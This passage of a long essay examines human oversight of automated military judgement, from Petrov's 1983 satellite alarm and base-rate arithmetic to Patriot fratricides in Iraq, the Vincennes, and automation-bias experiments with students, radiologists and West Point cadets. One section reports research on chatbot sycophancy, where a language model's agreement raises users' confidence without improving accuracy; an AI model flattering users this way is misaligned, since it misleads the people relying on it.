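Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The satellite system had joined the nuclear command network only that year. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight straight into a satellite's sensor, which registered it as the glare of a rocket motor. The computer reported one launch, then four more.

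Petrov decided that the alarm was false. RFE/RL and Physics Today both report several reasons he later gave: he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not entirely trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The lack of a radar signal was weak evidence at first, because the radars could detect a missile only once it rose above the horizon, about halfway through a 30-minute flight.

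Petrov's remaining reason to doubt the warning was that it showed only five missiles. He believed an American first strike would involve many more, which he could not have learned from the satellite. His reason was good but uncertain, since a small opening strike on the Soviet leadership might have looked much the same. A programmer could have given the computer a similar rule, but only after thinking of the case.

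The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war probably goes too far. He could not launch anything, and several higher command centres would have assessed the warning before the Soviet leadership acted. Soviet forces at the time were also organised mainly to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Still, his judgement removed one source of error on a dangerous night, and he could not know what his superiors would do with a confirmed alarm.

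Petrov then faced an investigation, and he believed that the investigators wanted to blame him for a system that the authorities had rushed into service. Officers who expect such treatment have a reason to pass the next alarm upwards without comment. The engineers responded better. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle, so that the sun could not blind both satellites at once.

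A sensor can also cause a false alarm while working perfectly. In January 1995 Russian radars correctly detected a large rocket rising off the Norwegian coast. It was a weather rocket, but it looked like the start of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin said that it led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019).

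### How much one alarm is worth

A short calculation explains why the second satellite mattered so much. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in any given hour of peacetime is 1 in 10 million, which is about one attack every 1,100 years. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000, or roughly once every 14 months. The chance that an alarm is real is the rate of true alarms divided by the rate of all alarms:

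0.99 × 0.0000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.0001 × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.00099

Over ten billion hours there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990. It would also raise a million false alarms, so about 1 in 1,000 alarms would be real.

A second sensor that is just as good and fails for entirely separate reasons would confirm 980 of the 990 real alarms, but only 100 of the million false ones. When both sensors signal an attack, the chance that it is real is 980 in 1,080, or about 91 per cent. If the second sensor instead shares the first one's fault, it goes wrong whenever the first one does, so its alarm adds no evidence that the attack is real.

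In a crisis, the chance of an attack in the next hour might be 1 in 1,000 before any alarm sounds. An alarm from the same sensors then implies a very different probability of attack than it would in calmer times.

| What the sensors report | Chance of attack, peacetime | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | About 1 in 1,000 | About 91% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | About 91% | Over 99.99% |
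| A second sensor with the same fault agrees | About 1 in 1,000 | About 91% |
| A second, independent sensor stays silent | About 1 in 100,000 | About 9% |

All the screens that showed the November 1979 alarm took their data from NORAD's computer, so its appearance at several command posts at once confirmed nothing, although it must have seemed to. The satellites and radars had detected no attack, which was strong evidence that the alarm was false. In June 1980 the fault was easier for officers to spot because the faulty chip sent different nonsense to different places.

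The crisis column is worrying because even if a second sensor detected nothing, which settled matters in 1979, there would still be a 9 per cent chance that missiles were on the way. Borning wrote that officers would be less ready to dismiss a warning as a computer error in a time of great tension. Training could not cure this because, on these numbers, the officers would be reasoning correctly: the same alarm is more likely to be genuine when an attack is more likely.

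The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which nobody can measure. Somebody has to estimate it from politics, intelligence and a view of the other side's intentions, and a frightened government could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. If the true chance of attack in that hour were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the probability of a real attack after a single alarm would be 9 per cent instead of 91. Software that includes such an estimate has the same problem.

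Unrelated errors can also seem connected. Borning retells a case from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising. American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Russian fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. People, rather than a computer, had combined the reports, and they saw a pattern because they were expecting one. One general reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's plan for an all-out nuclear attack.

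### Launch on warning

*Launch on warning* means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate once there is no doubt. Borning explains that firing early became appealing as missiles grew more accurate, because each side feared losing its own missiles in their silos. If a country launches in time, the enemy's warheads hit empty silos. The policy might also deter an attacker who hopes to win with a first strike. Submarines at sea weaken the case for launch on warning, because accurate missiles do not threaten them and they can retaliate later.

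The policy removes the conditions under which the earlier checks worked. Radar confirms a long-range missile about 15 minutes into a 30-minute flight, so waiting for a second kind of sensor uses up half the time available. Missiles from submarines arrive sooner. Wright estimates that a president would have perhaps ten minutes to decide. The decision to launch is also final. Wainstein and colleagues point out that bombers could take off on an ambiguous warning and turn back, but missiles could not.

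Borning expected any country with such a policy to switch it on only in a crisis. He thought this amounted to admitting that the warning system was too unreliable for everyday use, yet the country would then depend on it at the most dangerous moment. On the illustrative numbers, a government that launched on a single crisis alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in 11.

Handing the decision to a computer would save time, but Thompson argues in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* that it could never be safe, because designers cannot foresee every situation and nobody would be left to correct the software after a mistaken launch. This convincingly rebuts any claim that an automatic system would be infallible. But like the 1985 article, Thompson's argument does not compare the computer with a president, who can at least decide to wait because of something nobody wrote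 down.

The Soviet Union built a different sort of automation in the 1980s. The National Security Archive describes Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for use when nuclear bombs were exploding and contact with the leadership had been lost. A few people in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. Perimeter gave Soviet leaders less reason to fire on a mere warning, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. But it left the final decision to a few junior people and a lot of machinery.

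### Patriot in Iraq

Air-defence crews make this kind of decision far more often, with conventional weapons. Patriot is an American system of radars and interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, though it could also defend itself against missiles that home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged it a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable.

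Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The system had classified one as a radar-seeking missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died, including the Navy pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, Fox News reported, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar because the Americans had taken the battery for an enemy one.

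The board found that the crews had few ways to check the software. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio challenge, but this identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The links between Patriot and other radars were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust it. That training suited a heavy missile attack, in which a crew that stops to investigate each target will probably be hit, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

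The war shows the effect of base rates. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005 per cent of flights, but those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 targets in these engagements.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, repairing the identification system and connecting the radars. SpaceNews summed up the finding as too much autonomy for the machine, which is fair but incomplete. More control would help mainly alongside the other two changes, because an operator with the same wrong label, a broken identification system and no link to another radar has no information that the software lacks. Robert Everett, who had criticised the Strategic Computing Plan two decades earlier,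 was on the task force.

### When the machine was right

The crew of the USS Vincennes had plenty of control and, as Kahn and colleagues describe it, used it to overrule a correct identification. The crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. A crew that already expects an attack needs strong evidence to change its mind, and the evidence on the ship's own system was not enough.

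If the crew in such a case misread the correct information, a clearer display might fix the problem. It would do much less if they read the information correctly but refused to believe it because they had already made up their minds.

The obvious remedies for Patriot and the Vincennes are opposites. Patriot's operators would have had a better chance of catching the software's errors if they had been told to rely on it less, but the Vincennes crew needed to rely on theirs more. Requiring both the machine and the crew to identify a target as hostile before firing would have saved the Iranian airliner. It would not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the Patriot crews accepted the machine's mistake, and it would sometimes let a real attacker through.

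More time doesn't guarantee a better judgement. In September 1983, weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing 269 people. Borning notes that the airliner had been in Soviet airspace for over two hours and was about to leave.

### What a clean record can prove

The four famous nuclear alarms are too few to justify as much confidence as defence officials have drawn from them. After June 1980 Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable step. But even a check that fails half the time has a one in 16 chance of working four times in a row, and one that fails a tenth of the time has about a two in three chance.

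The sample is also biased. If one of these alarms had started a nuclear war, few people would be left to study the record, so those who study it will always find that the checks held. General George Butler, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1991, credited the escape from nuclear war to "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, and he suspected that divine intervention played the largest part.

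Smaller failures, however, would have left survivors, so their absence is some evidence. If human checks were weak, we would expect cases in which nuclear-armed bombers set off for the Soviet Union and turned back, or a president came close to ordering an attack. In the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, the response went no further than launching fighters and command aircraft and starting bomber engines. Together with the thousands of lesser alarms that officers resolved in those years, this is fairly good evidence that human checks work in peacetime, when attack is unlikely and an independent sensor is available.

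We can learn very little from these false alarms about how a human check would work in a crisis. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same false alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension with Moscow. Borning adds that nobody had tested the American and Soviet warning systems while both sides were on high alert. Petrov's case comes closest to such a test, but he was one officer with an unusual reason for doubt.

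People also contributed to the false alarms. They were running the tests that put a simulated attack on the live screens in 1979, and they deliberately recreated the faulty configuration in June 1980. It is therefore too generous to people to credit them with the rescue and blame the alarm on computers. But removing the officers who evaluate the warnings would not have prevented those errors, since engineers, testers and budget committees would still have been there to make them.

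## Why do people rely too much on automated judgement?

The Patriot crews in Iraq had almost no time and almost nothing to check the software's labels against, but people also rely too much on computers in much easier conditions. In an American experiment of the late 1990s, students at a simple flight simulator could check a computer's advice against gauges on the same screen. The experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate but the computer was not. When the two disagreed, the students followed the computer about two-thirds of the time.

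Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people rely too much on automated judgement. People may stop monitoring a situation because a machine is monitoring it, or feel that the responsibility has passed to the machine. After relying on it for long enough, they may no longer know enough to disagree with it. Relying on the machine is sometimes a good use of their time, which makes it hard to identify the cases when doing so is harmful. Most of the experiments on this used students, and none of the participants were in danger.

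### Computer advice against accurate gauges

*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the simulator experiment she and her colleagues set up. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students worked from the instruments alone. The other half also had a monitoring program that announced these events and told them what to do. The program failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six more.

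Students with the program missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Errors of commission were more frequent than these errors of omission, with students obeying an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the two groups as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design. The total scores are less alarming, because the students with the program responded correctly to more of the 100 events on average (88.67) than the students without it (83.68).

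A student who ignored the gauges and did exactly what the program said would have scored 88, because the program was right on 88 events. The real students made mistakes on about five of those events and responded correctly on between five and six where the program was wrong, so their supervision added less than one point. By a common test, a person and a machine work well together if the pair does better than either would alone. These pairs barely passed, although the instruments on the screen showed everything a student needed to score 100.

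The students underrated the program but still followed it too often. On average they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent for both. Asking operators how much they trust a system may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will catch its mistakes.

Students' feelings about responsibility were more closely correlated with their errors. Those who agreed that the program let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (0.66). They answered these questions after the flights, so some may only have been describing how they had behaved.

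The students had two five-minute practice runs and took part for course credit. Professionals know their instruments far better and have much more to lose, so the size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to them, though the tendency may. Skitka reports that a companion NASA study of pilots flying in two-person crews also found automation bias.

### A second person at the screen

Armed forces often have more than one person review a decision, which should help if the reviewers work independently. For example, if two reviewers each accept bad advice half the time, and they act only when both agree, they will act on bad advice a quarter of the time.

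Skitka tested this with 144 more students, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while working through two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The program again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. Across the whole experiment, students averaged 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 of commission. Neither telling them that they must verify the program's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made a significant difference. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error made fewer errors of commission, 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but just as many errors of omission.

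One possible reason is *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people did alone. A second reviewer may also make the first one less careful.

An experiment with 48 pairs could easily miss a modest benefit, and a co-pilot busy with multiplication is a poor reviewer. A military crew with fixed duties and years of training together might do better, but two people looking at the same label on the same screen are still a weaker check than they seem.

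### Steady machines and divided attention

Raja Parasuraman, who later helped devise the four-stage description of automation, studied how monitoring declines over time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice the malfunctions it missed.

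Some people used an automated system whose reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people using the constant system were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it had missed. Parasuraman and his co-authors concluded that constant reliability had made them complacent.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This helps to explain the first result, because people could do the job but did it less well when another task also needed their attention. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also gives attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias. It concludes that both affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

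This result probably applies to military work better than most do, because an operator in a command post or a missile battery nearly always has other tasks. Officers who only have to check a machine's output during an experiment, with no radio to answer and no other aircraft to track, may do it better than they would on duty.

### Losing the knowledge to disagree

In *Ironies of Automation*, published the same year as DARPA's Strategic Computing Plan, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) worried about a slower kind of damage. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, such as computer-controlled chemical plants. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the automatic system, take over if it went wrong, and do any other tasks they had not worked out how to automate.

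Taking over from an automated system requires skill that fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over when the plant is already behaving strangely, which requires more skill than running it normally.

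Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have the chance to learn that way.

An operator also needs to know what is happening now. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The naval officer with an unknown aircraft approaching has eight minutes at most. If she has spent the watch reading labels, she must use that time to work out for herself what the surrounding traffic is doing before she can judge whether this label fits.

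Monitoring doesn't keep people alert. Bainbridge cites experiments which suggest that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge concludes that the person monitoring a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task". If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging them.

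This argument is convincing when the person and the computer have the same information and the computer is better at using it, but weaker when the person knows something the computer doesn't. The officers who rejected the false attack warning of 1979 didn't have to redo NORAD's calculations, because they could see that the satellites had detected no launches. Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. A captain who couldn't sort 100 radar contacts unaided can still check whether one aircraft is climbing or descending.

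Bainbridge assembled other people's findings and examples from industry, and she did not measure how quickly judgement fades. Military staff often drill more than plant operators do. She also accepted that operators get plenty of experience when alarms are frequent, as they were at the American command posts, which held thousands of conferences about sensor readings. By the same reasoning, the systems that seldom need a person may require the most spending on training. If a navy's identification software is wrong once a year, the navy can't expect its officers to learn on the job from the software's mistakes.

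### When not checking is reasonable

Checking takes time, so nobody should check everything. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong in the case at hand, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* the harm the mistake would do if it got through, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a supply depot clerk uses software that gets one order in 100 wrong. A check catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, and each mistake that gets through takes 500 minutes to put right. Checking an order therefore saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 500 = 4 minutes on average, so a check is worthwhile if it takes one minute but not if it takes ten. The clerk is right to skip a ten-minute check, but some wrong orders will then go out, and an investigator who sees only those orders may conclude that the clerk trusted the software too much.

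Having to check a computer's work can even do harm. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operator still made all the decisions and also had to check the computer.

On the warship, both sides of the formula are large, because a mistake might kill everyone on an airliner and a delay might let an attacker through. It may be sensible for a crew to check very little during a mass missile attack and a great deal near a peacetime air route.

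The clearest sign of bias is a person following a machine when better evidence is already in view, because checking then takes almost no effort. Skitka's students come close to that, since the gauges were always right and only a glance away. But the students were also busy with the joystick, and their mistakes harmed no one, so it may have been reasonable for them to put little effort into checking. The number of errors alone isn't enough to tell bias from a reasonable choice to save effort. Experimenters would have to raise the stakes, or make the gauges easier to see, and find out whether the errors fell.

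The 1993 experiment is harder to explain as a sensible saving of effort. Some people had a system that was consistently poor, and anyone trying to save effort sensibly would have watched it more closely than a system that was poor only half the time. But the people whose systems performed consistently missed more failures. They seem to have responded to this consistency, which is a bad guide to how much checking a machine needs.

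The word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a decision to trust the computer. Someone who misses a fault that the computer did not announce may have made no such decision. The computer's announcements may have drawn their attention to the problems it did report.

### The accuracy paradox

Many researchers believe that people catch a smaller share of a machine's mistakes as the machine improves. Kahn and her colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and her colleagues infer from this that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely.

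That inference may well be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because an aid that is always accurate is both more accurate on average and steadier than a variable one. The 1993 experiment suggests that steadiness matters by itself. A link with accuracy would also have other plausible explanations, since a better machine gives people fewer mistakes to learn from and, on the formula above, less reason to check.

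Even if the paradox holds, a better machine doesn't necessarily let more mistakes through. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen to 1,000 recommendations.

| Machine's error rate | Mistakes it makes | Share the reviewer misses | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 1% | 10 | 80% | 8 |

When the error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the reviewer relaxes so much that more mistakes get through. At 1 per cent the reviewer is nearly useless, but fewer mistakes get through than with either of the other machines. A more accurate machine lets more mistakes through only if the reviewer's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the machine's error rate falls, and the miss rate can't exceed 100 per cent. The first machine let through 20 mistakes in 1,000 judgements, so any machine that is wrong less than 2 per cent of the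 time will do better, even if nobody checks it.

This is a strong argument for accurate machines, as long as they remain accurate. Suppose the third machine achieves its 1 per cent error rate in peacetime, and then a war begins. The enemy disguises its vehicles, civilians flee along military roads, and the error rate rises to 10 per cent. If the reviewer still misses 80 per cent of the mistakes, 80 mistakes will get through in every 1,000 judgements, four times as many as with the worst machine in the table and its more watchful reviewer.

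The paradox makes Ornstein's warning about unforeseen events more serious. When a machine has worked well for a long time, people have good reason to check it less, but that reason no longer holds when conditions change. By then the reviewers have stopped looking for mistakes, so they may not notice that the machine has become less accurate unless someone tells them.

### When machines choose as well as analyse

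The effect of a failure may also depend on how much of the decision the machine has taken over. The *lumberjack effect*, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the hypothesis that the more a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this hypothesis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Several of them had tested it in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation.

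The researchers counted automation as higher if it did more of the work within a stage, such as analysing information, or extended to a later stage, such as choosing an action. They then measured how often higher automation went with better performance, on a scale from −1 (always worse) to +1 (always better). The result was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand.

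Six experiments, including a simulated command-and-control task, compared a lower degree of automation, which only analysed information, with a higher degree, which chose an action. The figures were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure is uncertain because few of the six experiments tested a breakdown. It is plausible, though, because people who choose their own actions have to keep track of what is going on, and they need that knowledge if the machine stops.

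This finding doesn't show that analysis is safe to automate, though it seems to favour a common military arrangement in which software analyses the situation and an officer chooses the response. The tests covered breakdowns, an obvious kind of failure in which the machine stopped and people took over. A wrong label isn't obvious, because the software keeps working, as Patriot's did when it classified a British aircraft as a radar-seeking missile.

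The lumberjack effect may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it on licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power station simulator. A computer helped the crews carry out procedures, doing more of the work in some conditions than in others. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse and, by the researchers' measure, understood the situation better.

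Wickens and his colleagues reply that the computer never failed in the experiment. A valve failed to close, and a working assistant might well help people deal with that. They add that the researchers asked operators which readings were important, which doesn't test whether they knew what the readings were at that moment. The experiment also had only eight crews in each arrangement, so it could have missed a real effect. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. The first objection is strong enough to leave the main question open, as Wickens and his colleagues agree.

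The critics have a stronger objection about who took part in the original 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of them used anyone other than students. Of those four, only an experiment with air traffic controllers measured how people performed the main task after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. One experiment is too little evidence to rule out the lumberjack effect in a trained missile crew, and this one gives even less reason to assume that the effect occurs there.

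### Doctors and language models

Radiologists, like military analysts, are professionals who interpret ambiguous images, which makes them a closer comparison than students with joysticks. In an experiment with mammograms, wrong recommendations from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and the less experienced ones were more likely to follow the system. But Mosier, one of Skitka's co-authors, found with other colleagues that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

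The mammogram result is a strong reason to doubt that expertise makes human review reliable. It applies best to an analyst who studies satellite images at a desk, and less well to a crew under attack. A radiologist faces no enemy trying to deceive the software, and can usually ask for another scan.

People now rely too much on language models as well. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes January 2026 research from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. The researchers found that people who use these models spend less and less time examining the results or using their own judgement. Users relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

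Complacent people don't look for the mistake, but on this account people who surrender have seen it and accept the computer's answer anyway, so better evidence alone would not stop them. But people in an experiment may also accept a wrong answer because nothing depends on it. An intelligence analyst who knew that a wrong answer could put a family on a target list would have a strong reason to resist, though the thousandth answer of the month might not feel that important.

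People may also rely too much on a computer's answer because its form makes mistakes hard to spot. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", so that operators would know when to step in, but Kahn and her colleagues observe that AI mistakes now often look plausible. Skitka's students could expose a false instruction by glancing at a gauge, whereas an analyst who reads a fluent summary of 200 intercepted messages may have to read the messages themselves to discover that the summary is wrong. When checking takes more effort, people who weigh that effort sensibly will check less, even if they are no lazier or more trusting than the students were.

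Chatbots can also strengthen a user's existing mistake. Washington Technology quotes a Princeton paper of February 2026 on *sycophancy*, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user. The paper found that a popular chatbot's ordinary replies had much the same effect as confirming evidence, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". A commander who already suspects an attack could therefore become more certain of it after using such a system, without having learned anything.

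Widespread use of the same model creates a further problem for review. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, co-wrote a paper on how language models can make their users think alike. He told Washington Technology that the models can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive strategies that help them spot rare exceptions. If two analysts consult the same model and agree, their agreement may add little evidence that they are right, because the model could have misled them both.

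Real danger could increase or reduce people's reliance on these systems. It leaves less time for checking, which makes people more likely to accept whatever the screen shows, as the Patriot crews did. But fear can also lead people to reject a machine's indication that they are safe, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Experiments with students and radiologists provide a good deal of evidence about accepting a machine's output but very little about rejecting it out of fear, because the participants had no reason to expect an attack.

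## Do soldiers trust AI advice too much or too little?

Experiments have found soldiers trusting AI advice too much and too little. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, sometimes gave up a correct answer because a computer disagreed, though less often than civilians of about the same age. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a computer than when it came from human officers. Australian officer cadets made much the same decisions whether a computer's labels were right, wrong or missing.

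The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Some counted how often people changed their minds or approved strikes, while others asked officers what they would trust. A person who follows a machine's advice may be relying on it too much or just taking good advice, and nobody can tell which without knowing how accurate the advice was.

### Changing an answer on advice

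The largest of these experiments used civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, a task that a junior soldier might do. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds to look at each.

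Everyone answered before getting any advice. In most rounds, they then saw a message with the opinion of an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time.

People changed 23 per cent of their answers after advice. Advice that is randomly right half the time will contradict half of a person's answers, however accurate those answers are. So if people changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in about 46 per cent of those cases.

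Horowitz and Kahn found that how often people changed their answers after AI advice varied with how much they knew about AI. They combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. People with the lowest scores changed 20 per cent of their answers, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

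This curve shows reliance, not necessarily over-reliance, because it also counts people who were wrong and accepted a correction. Another of the study's results is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made on AI advice were improvements for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew a lot. However, few people were near the top of the knowledge scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI completely correctly.

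Many of the civilians also had good reason to take advice. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would have produced 2.5, so they had little accuracy to lose by listening to somebody else.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn had argued that there was no reason to expect the public to do this task differently from the people who would do it in the armed forces. They then tested that assumption with Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

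The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516) and the civilians in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). Those totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those rounds. The percentages therefore probably understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it.

Kahn and colleagues also analysed the 870 trials with wrong AI advice separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. These figures better measure how often bad advice misled people, and are about twice as high as the first pair because they exclude the trials with good advice. On either measure, cadets made the error less than half as often as civilians.

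The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 per cent right in the practice round, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. They therefore had more correct answers to lose to wrong advice, which makes their low error rate more impressive. But people who are usually right also have a better reason to ignore advice from an unfamiliar source. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, although the five practice aircraft were only a rough test of skill.

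By the researchers' measure, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this probably isn't strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so a rate of 45 per cent of all trials would mean that people turned down about nine in ten correct recommendations. The rate is probably this high because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", and kept that answer after the algorithm gave the same one, would then count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. The similar percentages therefore don't establish that the two groups were equally averse to AI, or that either was averse at all.

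The cadets may simply have been harder to persuade, since they changed their answers about as rarely after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an algorithm. They changed them nearly twice as often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told it was still in training, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, and it is sensible to consider evidence about testing. But in this experiment the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the one in training, so the descriptions were no guide to accuracy. A cadet who relies on such descriptions will do well only if the people who write them are honest and have tested the system in the right conditions.

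It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the civilians did, but knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. The researchers tested for a steady rise or fall with knowledge, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. Military training, motivation or the kind of person who goes to West Point might explain the result. The cadets were all at one American academy and 72 per cent of them were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43 per cent were men. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey.

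The civilians had also taken part three years earlier, in 2022, and many people became familiar with chatbots in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about AI, and that the average person's knowledge of it had probably changed little. The first point is sound for the recognition task, but it doesn't address how people treat an algorithm's advice about the aircraft, which was the subject of the experiment.

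Finally, the experiment tested only errors of commission. Cadets had no chance to reconsider in rounds without advice, so the results don't show whether they would notice an attacker that the software had failed to flag.

### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes experiments much closer to a targeting decision than a survey about identifying aircraft, in which nobody dies even in the scenario. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

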